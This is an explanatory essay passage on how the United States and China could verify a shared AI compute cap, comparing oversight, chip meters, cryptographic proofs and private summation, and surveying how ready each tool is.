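At their summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could easily derail the talks. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks an agreement can work without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But each side will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

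In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, start from claims that both sides could check rather than from a full treaty. They also want the two countries to develop verification tools in ways that both can trust. They conclude that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies.

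The paper's three approaches, oversight, infrastructure and proofs, differ in what a country must concede. Oversight requires it to admit foreigners to its facilities. Infrastructure requires it to attach devices such as meters or taps to its machines. The other side may have designed these devices, so they raise the same suspicions as an information barrier in a warhead inspection. Proofs are the easiest to accept politically because they require neither concession, and each country can write its own program to check them. For training, however, they are the furthest from working.

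Private computation can enforce a cap set either as a percentage of each country's compute or as an equal amount for both, but getting the countries to accept a cap may be harder than enforcing it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Suppose American developers have 600 units of compute and Chinese developers have 200. Capping capabilities research at 15% of each country's compute would allow 90 units in the United States and 30 in China, which preserves the three-to-one American lead. An equal cap of 50 units for each country would remove the lead, but American developers could then use only about 8% of their compute for capabilities research, while Chinese developers could use 25%.

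If two states shared a compute cap and published their total use, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. To keep their figures private, they would have to reveal no more than whether the total is within the cap, and do so rarely.

### What is ready today

Three companies could run the private addition now, with existing software and ordinary computers. Hash-tree commitments and proofs that a total matches a log are also well understood. Ansari rates the records cloud companies already keep for billing as usable today, although each company's records cover only that provider. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures.

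The meters are much less advanced. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track their operations, but engineers designed these for debugging, and a chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs, including tamper-resistant meters on chips and proofs of training, are the least mature. By one estimate he cites, developing such chip features would take 18 months to 4 years, and deploying enough of them would take another 4 years. In the meantime, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to build meters into every chip. Ansari also thinks the meters only need to show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and don't have to be unbreakable.

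No public prototype yet combines metered chips, a committed log checked by sampling, and a private sum of rivals' totals. Anthropic and OpenAI could try the steps after metering with self-reported figures, and METR, which has people inside both companies, could check some of the log entries. Such a trial would reveal disputes over definitions and labels while they could do little harm, well before anyone relied on the total.

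David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that governments that wanted to stop training today would probably have to shut data centres down and monitor them with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let them switch the data centres back on.
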